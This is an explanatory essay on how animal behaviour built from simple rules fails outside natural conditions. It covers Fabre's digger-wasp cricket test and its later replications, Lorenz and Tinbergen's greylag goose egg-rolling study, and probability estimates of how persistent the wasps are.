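# Sphexishness, ant mills and supernormal stimuli: how behaviour built from simple rules fails outside natural conditions

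## Simple rules, the ends they serve, and tests outside natural conditions

Many animals rely on simple rules for much of their behaviour. A ground-nesting bird rolls a stray egg back into the nest, a wasp stocks a burrow with paralysed insects for her larvae, and an ant follows the scent that other ants have left on the ground. Each rule tends to produce a useful result, such as a full clutch or a fed colony, though the animal may have no representation of that result. Such rules were among the main subjects of ethology, the biological study of behaviour, when it became established in the 1930s. Ethologists often studied a rule by changing one feature of the animal's surroundings so that the rule failed, then watching what the animal did next. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since used these failures to investigate whether an animal that fails in this way was ever pursuing a goal.

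One of three standard cases is the digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which paralyses crickets or grasshoppers and drags them to a burrow. The wasp leaves her prey at the entrance, goes down alone, then returns to pull it in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described, in a book published in 1879, an experiment in which he moved the cricket a few inches while she was below. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish", from the genus name, for behaviour that looks intelligent but proves mechanical when someone tests it.

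Army ants follow trail pheromone, a chemical that other ants lay on the ground. Sometimes a column closes on itself and the ants march in a circle, known as an ant mill. In experiments with nesting birds, researchers offered the birds artificial eggs, some much larger than their own, and recorded which ones they preferred. Ethologists call an artificial or exaggerated stimulus "supernormal" if it draws a stronger response than the natural one.

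### Cues and the range in which they work

A heuristic is a simple rule that links a cue to an action and usually serves an end without representing it. The cue is the feature of the world that triggers or steers the rule, such as prey lying at a nest entrance.

The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, concluded from a series of experiments that innate behaviour responds only to a few parts of a situation, never to the whole. The animal may sense the other parts, but they don't affect its response. When Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz showed birds cardboard models of flying birds, the models with a short neck, like a hawk's, triggered escape whatever the shape of the wings and tail. David Lack, whose work Tinbergen reviewed, found that English robins holding a territory would attack a bundle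 of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

In an ordinary wood, red breast feathers nearly always belong to a rival robin, so a robin that responds to the feathers alone will do about as well as one that recognises the rival, even though attacking a loose tuft looks stupid. Lorenz made the general point in *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937) that a simple combination of stimuli is enough, provided that it marks the situation in which the response is biologically right. Natural conditions are the range of situations in which a rule evolved or in which the animal learned it. Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance outside that range.

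Experience can change how much a cue misleads an animal. Tinbergen also reported that a male cichlid, reared in isolation by the zoologist Seitz, courted objects as crude as a silvery ball. Males that had grown up normally never courted any model, however accurate. One isolated fish is weak evidence, but it suggests that an innate rule may start out broad and become more selective with learning, so a test on an inexperienced animal can overstate how easily the species is fooled.

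How well a simple rule achieves its end in ordinary life is a separate question from what happens when someone breaks the link between the cue and that end, for instance by presenting a robin's feathers without the robin. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a rule can work very well in one situation and very badly in the other.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the rounded objects a goose finds beside her nest are her own eggs. She gains *b* by recovering an egg and loses *c* by retrieving anything else. If she retrieves everything, she gains, on average, *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* per object. If she first examines each object, losing *k* every time, and never makes a mistake, she gains *pb* − *k*. Examining is therefore better only if *k* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*. If 999 objects in 1,000 are eggs, *k* must be less than a thousandth of *c*.

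These numbers are invented, and the calculation does not prove that natural selection produced such a trade-off in a real species. But it shows that a rule that fails every time in an experiment may still be the better rule to have. An experimenter who puts down a wooden ball sets *p* to zero for that trial. The trial can show how the rule fails, but not how often geese come across wooden balls in the wild.

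### The greylag goose and the displaced egg

Lorenz and Tinbergen published the classic study of such a rule in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). The greylag nests on the ground, and eggs sometimes end up outside the nest. When the sitting goose sees one, she fixes her gaze on it, stretches her neck out fully and moves towards it in a low waddle she uses in no other situation. Once the underside of her bill touches the egg, her neck muscles quiver with tension and she slowly draws her neck in, rolling the egg back towards the nest.

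An egg tends to veer to one side as it rolls, so the goose moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course. Sometimes she still loses it, returns to the nest, sees the egg outside and repeats the whole movement. In natural conditions, the rule does not depend on any single pull succeeding, because an egg that stays in view keeps triggering new attempts.

Lorenz took the egg away after the goose had begun rolling it to her nest. She kept drawing her head back towards the nest as though the egg were still under her bill.

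The sight of the egg outside the nest is the releasing stimulus, the part of a situation that sets off a particular response. Tinbergen preferred the term "sign stimulus" and distinguished it from "releaser", which Lorenz had reserved for structures and movements that evolved to send signals to other members of the species. The robin's red breast is a releaser. The goose's egg is a releasing stimulus but not a releaser, because it did not evolve as a signal. Other objects can act as releasing stimuli in place of an egg. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate objects of widely varying size and colour, as long as they are rounded.

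The pull of the neck is the standard example of a fixed action pattern, the ethologists' term for a stereotyped movement sequence that, once triggered, tends to run to its end. The sideways correction, however, depends on where the egg is from moment to moment. The word "taxis" in the title of the 1938 study refers to orienting movements of this sort. Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, described orienting mechanisms as those that determine in what direction, and not only when, an animal performs a motor pattern. On this analysis, even the textbook case of rigid behaviour combines a fixed pull with a flexible correction. If the egg is removed, the pull should continue but the correction should stop, because there is nothing left to correct. Retellings of the experiment usually add that the correction does stop.

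It is less certain than the textbooks suggest that the pull itself is fixed. *Looking at Behavior through Control Theory Glasses* (Marken, 2002) discusses an online simulation, *Fixed Action Pattern*, that offers a rival account: the goose may be controlling the pressure of the egg against her bill rather than running off a programme. In the simulation, a person moves a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, and the program then disconnects the mouse from the cursor without warning. For some time afterwards, the person goes on making the movements that would have kept the cursor in place, and so does a simple feedback model doing the same task.

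The fact that the goose carries on does not by itself establish a fixed programme, since a feedback system will also carry on for a while. The simulation shows only that the feedback account is possible. The two accounts seem to differ in how long the movement should last. A programme should run to its usual end at the nest, whereas a controller that has lost its input should sooner or later do something different. A report that the goose "continued", with no further detail, is therefore not enough to tell which account is right.

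*Ethology* (1964), a review in the journal *Tuatara*, recounts how facts accumulated that the theories of Lorenz and Tinbergen could not accommodate without revision. One complaint was that Lorenz seemed to divide all behaviour into the innate and the learned, with nothing in between. Critics also said that Tinbergen's model of instinct, a built-in motivational system that worked rather like a hydraulic device, assumed innateness and had little physiological credibility. Tinbergen conceded much of this, according to Beer's *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (2020). Instead of "fixed action pattern", some ethologists came to prefer the term "modal action pattern", which implies a most common form with variation around it.

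The older picture is still taught. NC State University's *Sand Wasps and Fixed Action Patterns*, for example, presents a digger wasp's hunting and nest-stocking as a series of fixed action patterns, though it notes that some related wasps are less rigid. The evidence supports little more than the cautious wording that such a pattern "tends to run to its end".

In *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, a textbook of comparative ethology, Lorenz (1978) distinguished the end a behaviour serves, meaning what it contributes to survival, from the animal's own aim. He held that animals can strive for an aim by variable means, but that the aim is often just to perform the innate movement. The woodpecker finch, for example, uses a cactus spine to poke insects out of crevices. Lorenz reported that a hungry finch offered a good spine and a fat larva side by side will often reach for the spine first. The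 bird seems to want to poke, even though the function of poking is to get food. Definitions of goal-directed behaviour differ on how to classify such cases, but calling something the end of a behaviour does not imply that the animal wants it.

### Fabre's thesis about instinct

Half a century before the ethologists, Fabre drew a much broader conclusion from failures of this kind. As the philosopher Fred Keijzer summarises it in *The Sphex story* (2013), Fabre held that instincts are perfectly adapted to natural conditions but cannot cope with the artificial ones an experimenter creates. Fabre based this thesis on several experiments besides the one with the displaced cricket, but not all of them support it.

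In one experiment, Fabre tested a Languedocian Sphex, a wasp that drags a large bush-cricket home by its antennae. He cut off the antennae, and the wasp took hold of the stumps, which were barely a millimetre long. When he cut off the stumps, she seized one of the palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. He removed the palps as well, and she tried to grip the head, but it was too big for her jaws and she kept slipping off. She never tried a leg, and when Fabre offered her one, and then the tip of the cricket's egg-laying organ, she refused both. When he returned two hours later, the burrow was open, the prey was where he had left it and the wasp was gone.

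Fabre concluded that the wasp was utterly incapable of using a leg in place of an antenna, and he may have been right. But she had already changed her grip twice, without apparent difficulty, when he removed the part she usually held. Her behaviour was flexible within limits, so she was not quite as helpless as the thesis suggests.

Another experiment supports Fabre's view better. A wasp of the same species had stored her prey, laid an egg on it and begun to seal the burrow. Fabre pushed her aside, opened the passage and took out both prey and egg. The wasp went in, stayed a few moments, came out and sealed the empty burrow with the usual care. Fabre left it for nearly a week in case she was saving it for later use, but it was still closed and empty. He thought that instinctive acts form a chain, in which each act compels the animal to perform the next, whether or not the next still serves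 a purpose.

Another of his own trials suggests that the chain is not quite that strict. He took the prey of a White-edged Sphex from the mouth of her burrow before she had brought it in. She searched for it, went below, came up and sealed the burrow for good. She had stored no prey and so had nothing to lay an egg on, yet she went on to the last step without completing the middle ones.

Fabre also had evidence against the other half of his thesis, that instinct is perfect in natural conditions. The Yellow-winged Sphex usually puts four crickets in each cell, and larvae that Fabre reared would eat four and little more, but some cells held only three or two. At the foot of the sloping banks where the wasps nested, he found paralysed crickets that had slid down when the wasps briefly left them. He inferred that the wasp hunts a set number of times and does not keep track of how many crickets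 reach the cell. The inference is indirect, since he did not follow one wasp through all her trips. If it is right, the wasp's rule can fail even in natural conditions.

Fabre believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, and he argued that an instinct could never have varied appreciably, because any deviation would have meant extinction. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, Darwinians who admired his work, began studying solitary wasps after reading him and came to the opposite view. As Keijzer recounts, they reported in their 1898 book that the digger wasps they watched varied in every detail, from the shape of the nest to the method of stinging. The disagreement continued among ethologists as the "fixity versus variability" debate.

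Fabre claimed that instinct is perfect under natural conditions and helpless outside them. Either claim could be false while the other is true. A rule that often went wrong in an undisturbed colony would count against the first, and an animal that changed its routine after a few rounds of interference would count against the second.

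## How often a digger wasp repeats her routine when her prey is moved

Naturalists have repeatedly tested the claim that instinct is helpless outside natural conditions, using a method Fabre devised for digger wasps. In this cricket test, the experimenter moves the prey away from the entrance while the wasp is in her burrow and counts how often she starts the routine again. Six researchers or pairs published results between 1879 and 1985. Fabre reported both the longest run, forty repetitions, and the shortest, two or three, in the same species.

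Fabre and the Peckhams described their tests in their own books. The counts for the four later studies, by Baerends, Teschner, Ribi and Ribi, and Brockmann, come from Keijzer's history of the test.

### The routine and the step the test interrupts

Fabre described the routine in most detail for the Yellow-winged Sphex, which hunts crickets. The wasp digs her burrow before she hunts.

1. She lays the cricket down so that its antennae touch the mouth of the burrow. The cue is her arrival at her own nest with prey.
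2. She lets go and runs down the burrow alone. The cue is the cricket lying in place at the entrance.
3. She turns round and, a few seconds later, puts her head out. The cue is uncertain, and may be no more than reaching the bottom.
4. She seizes the cricket by the antennae and pulls it down. The cue is a cricket within reach of the entrance.
5. When the cell is stocked, usually with three or four crickets, she lays an egg on one of them and seals the cell. Fabre thought that the cue was the number of hunting trips she had made.

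Fabre estimated that a female lays about thirty eggs in a season. She provides up to four crickets for each egg, so she would go through the first four steps as many as 120 times.

Most of these cues are inferences from the order of events. The cue for step 4 has the best support, because it is the one the cricket test removes. This cue is fairly exact in the great golden digger, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, an American species that catches grasshoppers and their relatives. The prey must lie within about 3 centimetres of the entrance, in line with the mound of dug earth, with its head towards the hole. Otherwise, the wasp usually repositions it and goes down again, though she occasionally tries to pull it in by another part of its body.

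The experimenter moves the cricket while the wasp is underground, during step 2 or step 3. When she puts her head out, the cricket is a few inches away and the cue for step 4 is missing. She drags the cricket back to the entrance, which is step 1. That provides the cue for step 2, so she goes down alone again, and the experimenter can move the cricket again.

If each step depended only on what was in front of the wasp at that moment, every round would be the same as the first, and nothing in the routine would stop the loop. A wasp that breaks out must therefore either have kept some trace of the earlier rounds or have changed its behaviour by chance.

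A wasp can be made to repeat her routine only if she leaves her prey at the entrance and goes in alone. In *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre described a relative, the Mantis-killing Tachytes, that instead lands at her burrow and goes straight in with the prey trailing behind her. A beetle-hunting *Cerceris* puts her prey down briefly, but then backs into the burrow and pulls the beetle in after her. Fabre could not see why the Yellow-winged Sphex did not do the same, since her tunnel is wide enough.

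A similar loop can arise without an experimenter. Fabre watched the White-edged Sphex put down her locust several times on the way home to run ahead and look into the burrow. On sloping ground the locust sometimes rolled to the bottom. If she found it, she hauled it back up and might then leave it on the same slope again.

### Fabre's results at three sites

In the first colony Fabre tested, he moved one wasp's cricket forty times. Each time she brought it back to the entrance and went down alone, and he gave up before she did. The other wasps he tried there were just as persistent, though he gave no counts for them. When he returned the next year, a new generation nesting on the same spot behaved the same way.

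Fabre then found a second colony of the same species some distance away. The first wasp he tested there fetched her cricket and went down alone two or three times. After that she stood astride it, took it by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours also stopped repeating the routine, some sooner than others. The next day, he repeated the experiment in another place, and the wasp there repeated the routine every time.

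Fabre attributed the difference between colonies to heredity. Young wasps nest where their parents nested, so he regarded a colony as something like a family line and concluded that some lines were cleverer than others. The second year at the first colony fits this idea, but the two generations shared a site as well as ancestry, so something about the soil or the shape of the burrows could also have made the wasps persist. Separating the two explanations would have required moving young wasps from one site to the other, which Fabre did not report trying.

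Fabre also decided that the wasps that stopped repeating the routine were a minority. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for treating endless repetition as the normal case. Wasps had kept repeating the routine at two sites and stopped at one, and the number of wasps at each site is unknown.

Fabre tried the test on other species too. The White-edged Sphex gave results "similar in all respects", but he reported no count and did not know whether the species' behaviour varied from place to place. When he later tested Panzer's Tachytes, another locust-hunter, the wasp went down her burrow alone however often he pulled back her prey, but again he gave no number. He compared her to the Yellow-winged Sphex, as an animal that learns nothing, and did not mention the colony whose wasps had broken out of the routine.

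### The Peckhams' single wasp

George and Elizabeth Peckham published their test in a two-page paper in 1900 and ended their 1905 book with it. They tested one great golden digger, which they called *Sphex ichneumonea*. In *Wasps*, they write that they first let her bring in a grasshopper undisturbed, to learn her normal routine. She dropped the grasshopper about six inches from the nest, ran in, came out and carried it to the entrance. Then she ran down head first, turned round, came up and pulled it in by the head.

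The next day they moved the grasshopper back five or six inches while she was below. She carried it to the entrance and went down again four times. The fifth time she found it out of place, she seized it by the head and dragged it backwards into the nest without stopping.

They repeated the test the next day, and she carried the grasshopper in head first after they had moved it four times. That wording could mean she returned it to the entrance four times or only three. On the last day she put the grasshopper back at the entrance and ran inside seven times before dragging it in, again backwards.

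On the first day, when the wasp was undisturbed, she dropped her grasshopper about six inches from the entrance. So when the Peckhams moved it five or six inches, they put it roughly where she might have left it herself. Bringing it to the entrance and then going down alone was her ordinary response to prey at that distance, but she would not ordinarily find the prey back there again and again.

She showed no sign of remembering the solution overnight. She began each day with the full routine, and she took longest on the last day. Whatever changed during a session seems to have worn off by the next, but three tests of one wasp cannot establish much about her memory.

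Peckham and Peckham concluded that the wasp had adapted through intelligence. They defined intelligent acts as conscious ones that experience can modify to some degree. The test supports the second part of that definition, since she changed her behaviour after several failures, but it provides no evidence about consciousness. They still listed her stop at the entrance among her instincts and wrote that she never varies the order of her routine under natural conditions.

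### Longer and shorter runs in caterpillar-hunting wasps

In 1941 Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, studied the question with the more careful methods of ethology, and marked the wasps so that he could recognise individuals. He worked on *Ammophila campestris*, which entomologists later renamed *A. adriaansei*. This wasp leaves a caterpillar beside her burrow, digs the entrance open, goes in head first and comes out backwards. She then turns round so that her abdomen is over the hole and her head faces the caterpillar, which she seizes and drags in.

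Baerends could make a wasp repeat her routine as many as twenty times by moving the caterpillar. Eventually she broke out of the repetition by shortening the routine. She stopped digging and going inside first, and let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round before seizing it again and backing in with it.

Baerends used a hierarchy of internal states, which he called *Stimmungen* (German for "moods"), to explain both why a wasp keeps repeating her routine and why she eventually does something else. In each state, an animal performs only the actions that belong to that state. Drawing in a caterpillar is a low state in the hierarchy with few actions, so a wasp that fails has only a few other actions to try. This explains why a wasp might repeat herself for a long time and then change, but it does not predict how long, and three repetitions would have fitted the theory about as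 well as twenty.

In 1959, Walter Teschner objected that the early reports were too imprecise to trust and repeated the work with Baerends's methods. He confirmed the maximum of twenty repetitions in *A. adriaansei*, but the related *A. sabulosa* never went beyond three or four.

Some of Teschner's *A. sabulosa* turned round inside the burrow and came out head first. Others came out backwards and turned above ground, as *A. adriaansei* does. A wasp that turns inside gets into position to pull her prey while she is underground, so to break the routine she has to do something new and turn at the entrance. These wasps still managed it after three or four rounds. Those that turned above ground took no longer, and they broke the routine by skipping the trip underground and turning quickly. Where a wasp turns therefore does not explain why one species persisted so much longer than the other.

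Teschner also tested a single *Podalonia affinis*, a digger wasp that turns inside her nest. The wasp repeated the routine fifteen times, then came up so fast that she seized the caterpillar before he could move it. She had become quicker but still went inside to turn. The experiment ended there, so it is hard to say what she would have done next.

His most inventive wasp, number 91, changed her routine without his having to move her prey. She had nested on a steep, sandy slope. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round and failed to catch hold of it in time. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned. Then she seized it and pulled it in. She had changed two steps of the routine and added another, whereas Baerends's wasps only had to leave something out.

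Teschner and Baerends agreed that the wasps showed both fixity and variability, but they differed in emphasis. Baerends suspected that much of the variation was only apparent, because a fixed action looks different when local conditions steer it differently. That may explain why a wasp approaches her burrow from another side, but it is a less convincing explanation when a wasp does one thing six times and then something else on the same slope with the same caterpillar.

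In a much briefer report, Ribi and Ribi tested *Sphex cognatus* in 1979 and found that a wasp would repeat the visit "several times" before she took her prey straight into the hole. This adds another species in which wasps eventually stop repeating the routine, but "several times" is too vague to compare its persistence with that of the others.

### Brockmann's test of thirty-one wasps

Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is by far the most systematic. She spent five years on the great golden digger, the species the Peckhams had tested, and the cricket test was one part of her work. She tested thirty-one wasps, using sixteen fixed positions around the entrance, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in each of four directions at right angles. One was the place where the wasp herself had left the prey. Brockmann put the prey at the other fifteen in random order, and then in the usual place.

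Twelve wasps went through all fifteen displacements, bringing the prey back and going down alone each time. Ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in from one of the displaced positions. Five gave up looking for the prey, and the remaining four stopped early for other reasons.

Whenever Brockmann put the prey back in the usual place, the wasp drew it in. This is a useful control because it shows that the twelve wasps that had just repeated the visit fifteen times were still able and ready to complete the routine once the cue for step 4 was back.

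The five wasps that gave up support neither side of the old dispute, because they neither repeated the routine endlessly nor solved the problem. Giving up is the worst outcome for the larva, at least if the wasp never replaces the lost prey. A wasp that keeps repeating the routine still has her grasshopper and will store it once the interference stops.

NC State University's teaching page describes the same three kinds of behaviour in this species but gives no numbers. Some wasps repeat the visit, some abandon the nest and some drag the prey straight in. The page contrasts them with the Languedocian Sphex, which it presents as inflexible. But Fabre saw both flexible and inflexible behaviour within one species, the Yellow-winged Sphex. One wasp repeated her routine forty times, while others abandoned the routine after two or three rounds.

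Some of Brockmann's ten breakouts may have been easier than others. Prey 2 centimetres from the hole is closer to the normal cue than prey 8 centimetres away, so a wasp might pull it in without changing her routine much. Keijzer does not say from which positions the ten wasps took their prey, or after how many rounds.

Brockmann later retested fourteen wasps. Four remained stuck, five broke out, and Keijzer does not say what happened to the other five. The share that broke out was 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent (ten of thirty-one) in the first test. If the wasps had learned from the first test, the rise would probably have been clearer, but too few were tested to rule out some learning.

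### Whether luck could explain the differences

The table lists the tests in order, but groups Fabre's together. "Not given" means Fabre, or Keijzer for the later studies, reports no number.

| Test | Species | Wasps | Repetitions | What ended the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged Sphex | Not given | 40 in one wasp | Fabre stopped |
| Fabre, second colony | Yellow-winged Sphex | Not given | 2 or 3 in the first wasp | Wasps broke out |
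| Fabre, third site | Yellow-winged Sphex | Not given | Every trial, number not given | Fabre stopped |
| Fabre | White-edged Sphex | Not given | Not given | Fabre took the prey away |
| Fabre | Panzer's Tachytes | Not given | Not given | Fabre stopped |
| Peckham and Peckham | Great golden digger | 1 | 4, 4 (or 3) and 7 | Wasp broke out each time |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Not given | Up to 20 | Wasps broke out |
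| Teschner | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Not given | Up to 20 | Wasps broke out |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Not given | Up to 3 or 4 | Wasps broke out |
| Teschner | *Podalonia affinis* | 1 | 15 | Wasp seized the prey first |
| Ribi and Ribi | *Sphex cognatus* | Not given | "Several" | Wasps broke out |
| Brockmann | Great golden digger | 31 | 15 in twelve wasps | 12 reached the limit, 10 broke out, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish |

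These results could differ so much because the wasps differ, or because every wasp has the same modest chance of abandoning the routine on each round and some take longer by chance. Suppose a wasp abandons the routine with probability *p* on every round, whatever has happened before. The chance that she repeats it *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.2, the chance of forty repetitions is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500.

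The assumed rate of 0.2 is reasonable for the Peckhams' wasp. If she repeated her routine fifteen times and broke it three times, her rate of breaking it was 3 in 18, or about 0.17. At that rate, the chance of forty repetitions is still about 1 in 1,500.

Fabre tested several wasps in his first colony but gave a count there only for the one that lasted forty rounds, so it is fairer to calculate the chance that any of them would last that long. Even if he had tested a hundred wasps, each with a *p* of 0.2, that chance would have been only about 1 in 75. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the wasps in his first colony very probably broke out of the routine less readily than the Peckhams' wasp did.

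The difference between Fabre's own colonies is harder to assess. Forty repetitions are fairly plausible only if *p* is small; at 0.07 the chance is about 1 in 18. But a wasp with a *p* of 0.07 would also break out of the routine within four rounds about one time in four, so the first wasp in the second colony could have had the same *p* and broken out early by chance. The other wasps in that colony are stronger evidence of a difference, because several wasps in a row with that *p* would be unlikely to all break out so early. But Fabre did not record how many there were or how many rounds each of them took.

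Only Brockmann's figures allow a similar calculation for a whole group. Twenty-two wasps either broke out of the routine or reached the limit of fifteen rounds, and twelve of them reached it. If *p* were 0.2, about one wasp in 28 would last that long, so fewer than one of the twenty-two would be expected to reach the limit. A *p* of about 0.04 would fit much better. At that rate about one wasp in five would repeat the routine forty times, so Fabre's most famous wasp would not have been extraordinary among Brockmann's.

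If the Peckhams' wasp had a rate of 0.04, however, the chance of her breaking out as early as she did in all three tests would have been about 1 in 100. A species difference cannot explain this, because she belonged to the same species as Brockmann's wasps. But the Peckhams moved the prey about 13 to 15 centimetres, roughly twice as far as Brockmann's most distant position, and wasps may respond differently at that distance.

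Brockmann's totals also don't show whether her wasps differed from one another. If all of them had the same low rate of breaking out, the breakouts should have been spread fairly evenly over the fifteen rounds. If some wasps were very persistent while others broke out readily, most of the breakouts should have come early. The retest could help to decide between the two, because persistent wasps should get stuck twice. Checking this would require each wasp's record, and Keijzer gives only the totals.

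The calculation holds only if *p* stays constant. If a wasp that starts at 0.2 becomes more likely to break out of the routine with each failure, as one would expect if she is learning, a run of forty is even less likely than calculated. If repetition makes her more settled in the routine, such a run is more likely than calculated.

Comparing maximum counts, which are all that exist for the *Ammophila* species, is also risky. When *p* is 0.2, a wasp breaks out after four repetitions on average, but about one test in 87 will still produce a run of twenty or more. Baerends's maximum could therefore have come from wasps that usually gave up much sooner. Teschner independently reached the same maximum, which eases this concern, but without the number of tests or the average run, nobody can say how persistent a typical *A. adriaansei* is.

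No count could show that a wasp would repeat the routine forever. Fabre's wasp was still repeating it after forty rounds, when he stopped, and Brockmann's twelve wasps were still repeating it after fifteen, when she put the prey back in its usual place. Some of them might have changed their behaviour on the next round, and some might have continued until dark.

The counts indicate that repetition is common. In every species with a reported result, at least some wasps repeated the visit, usually more than once. But researchers also saw wasps break out of the routine in five of the eight species. Of the other three, Fabre tested two without reporting a count, and Teschner tested only one wasp of the third, which snatched her caterpillar before he could move it again. Endless repetition is therefore not the rule, even in the Yellow-winged Sphex, the species in which Fabre reported it.

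## What the wasp gains by entering and inspecting the nest

The repeated trips underground in the cricket test look stupid only if the wasp gains nothing from them. Biologists who studied digger wasps have suggested that she may go in to turn round, to keep her prey from jamming in the tunnel, or to check for parasites and rivals. Any of these would be a reason to go in once, but it is harder to say whether they are also reasons to go in again a minute later. People who retell the story usually treat the trip as an inspection, which a wasp should not need to repeat so soon.

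### Turning round and keeping the tunnel clear

Teschner argued that those of his *Ammophila sabulosa* that turned round underground did so to get into position to pull the caterpillar in. When he moved the caterpillar, the wasp had to come right out to fetch it and lost that position, which she regained by going in again. Keijzer reports that Teschner thought a need to turn might also help explain why the wasps in older reports kept going back in, though those reports did not make clear whether the wasps used the trip to turn round.

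Fabre's Yellow-winged Sphex and the Peckhams' great golden digger both came up head first, so they must have turned around somewhere below. But the digger could bring in her prey without turning first, because on one day of the test she ended the series by walking into the burrow head first with her grasshopper.

Turning round in the nest chamber cannot explain the repeated entries in the species Baerends tested, because the wasp never turns round there. Baerends could still make her go in as many as twenty times. *Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder* (Baerends and van Roon, 1938) describes how females of this species, then called *Ammophila campestris*, behaved on a Dutch heath.

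The wasp may go in to clear sand. Her nest is a single chamber about 3 centimetres below the surface, and she has to dig out a plug of sand each time she returns. Baerends and van Roon noticed that she often removes a little more sand once she is inside. In the cricket test, however, she could already have done this on the previous round, so a second clearing would be useful only if more sand had fallen in while she was fetching the caterpillar.

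Brockmann had a different explanation for the great golden digger. She thought the wasp's habit of repositioning her prey and going in again was "almost certainly an adaptive response" to the risk of prey getting stuck in the nest when pulled in backwards. If a wasp backs down the tunnel ahead of her grasshopper, a jam could block her way out.

This accounts well for how carefully she lines up the prey with its head towards the hole, but less well for her going in afterwards, unless she is also checking that the tunnel is clear. The ten wasps in Brockmann's test that dragged their prey straight in from a displaced position could help settle this, because their prey should have jammed more often than usual, but Keijzer does not say whether it did. The Peckhams' wasp took her grasshopper straight in on three days, and they mention no jam.

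### Parasites and rivals

A burrow may also contain something dangerous. Great golden diggers nest close together and sometimes share a burrow, but according to the Encyclopedia of Life, they fight if they meet inside while one is bringing in prey. A wasp with a grasshopper in her jaws would struggle to fight in a narrow tunnel, so it makes sense for her to look inside first.

Rivals can also harm the offspring. Field, Savill and Foster (2023), in *Brood parasites that care*, report that females of the heath sand-wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, alternate between starting their own nests and intruding on those of unrelated females, where they replace the owner's egg with their own.

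Teschner suggested that parasites might explain why a wasp keeps going back in. They are common around the nests. Baerends and van Roon once saw a parasitic fly waiting on the rim while a wasp was below with her caterpillar. She came up after five seconds and immediately chased the fly away.

The best evidence on when parasites attack comes from a Californian species, *Ammophila dysmica*. *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* (Rosenheim, 2021) draws on observations of 359 nests over six summers. The main parasite was a cuckoo wasp, *Argochrysis armilla*, which lays its eggs in other wasps' nests. It finds a nest while the owner is digging, learns the location and keeps watch for hours or days until she returns with a caterpillar. A fly, *Hilarella hilarella*, drops live larvae down the shaft from the rim. Both parasites usually attack while the nest is open and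 the owner is stocking it.

That timing fits poorly with Teschner's suggestion, because a wasp that looks inside before she brings in the caterpillar is too early to detect most of the attacks. Every extra trip also keeps the nest open longer, which gives a waiting parasite more time.

She can still gain something by detecting an attack. Rosenheim found that a wasp was much less likely to add a second caterpillar if a parasite had entered the nest during the first delivery. This suggests that she noticed the parasite, though the evidence is weaker than an experiment's because he did not choose which nests the parasites entered. In an earlier study of the same species, Rosenheim (1987) reported that wasps cleaned their nests more intensively after detecting parasites. Cleaning removed some of the fly larvae but not the eggs of the cuckoo wasp, which glues them to the caterpillar or the cell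 (Rosenheim and Sandri, 2025).

However, a wasp may not detect parasites in a quick inspection. Rosenheim cites a 2004 experiment by Field and Brace in which heath sand-wasps failed to recognise newly deposited larvae of another parasitic fly, *Metopia*. The mothers abandoned the nest a day later, when the larvae had had time to kill the egg.

The turning explanation applies most clearly to every round of the cricket test, because a wasp that turns underground has to get back into position each time she fetches her prey. A rival or parasite could have arrived since the last check, but that is unlikely in so short a time, and the wasp would be making many trips to guard against a small risk.

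### Prey that disappears without an experimenter

Brockmann discussed six natural reasons why a great golden digger wasp's prey might be missing when she comes up from her nest. Keijzer mentions the number but does not list the reasons. Other observers have described some of the ways wasps lose prey. Fabre described locusts rolling down slopes, and Teschner described caterpillars that often slid away from nests on sandy banks. Lechner (2022), in *The Stubborn Tenacity of Female Sphex pensylvanicus*, discusses katydids taken from great black wasps that nested behind a retaining wall in Iowa.

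Missing prey is therefore not wholly outside natural conditions. What is unusual about the cricket test is that the prey goes missing every time.

Suppose the prey is moved on a fraction *v* of the wasp's trips underground, and she always fetches it and goes in again. On average, she needs 1/(1 − *v*) trips before she finds the prey where she left it. That is about 1.1 trips if it is moved one time in ten, and only two even if it is moved half the time. If an experimenter moves it every time, *v* is 1 and she never finds it where she left it.

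The rule therefore does the wasp little harm as long as prey seldom goes missing, and even a small benefit from going in can outweigh that harm. This is a reason for her to have the rule, but not to keep following it after fifteen losses in a row. By then she has good evidence that the prey will disappear again, and she would do better to risk a jam. A wasp on a steep slope could face much the same problem without any experimenter, so natural selection might favour some ability to change.

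Teschner's wasp 91 did invent a new way of handling her prey after six failures on a slope. But she had been losing her caterpillar as she turned round above the hole, not while she was underground, so her solution does not show that a wasp can leave out an unnecessary trip into the nest.

### Visits to growing larvae

Many digger wasps stock a cell, seal it and never return. Some *Ammophila* species instead keep feeding the larva after it hatches, which biologists call progressive provisioning. These wasps also visit the nest before they have caught any prey. Such visits can also be called "inspection", but they differ from those in the cricket test, where the wasp has already caught a caterpillar or cricket and left it outside.

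Baerends and van Roon marked wasps with spots of paint and found that each looked after at least three nests at a time. A wasp usually visited a nest empty-handed before she brought food to it. They suspected she was checking whether the larva needed food, but thought it too early to conclude this.

Baerends then tested the idea by changing what was in the nests, using a method described in *Het raadsel van de kleine rupsendooder* (Adriaanse and Baerends, 1944). Fine tweezers and hooks damaged the entrance, so he replaced the real nests with plaster ones that he could open easily. He made each swap when the wasp came home with a caterpillar, because her urge to enter was strongest then. The wasps fed their larvae normally in the plaster nests, as long as the ground around the entrance looked the same as before.

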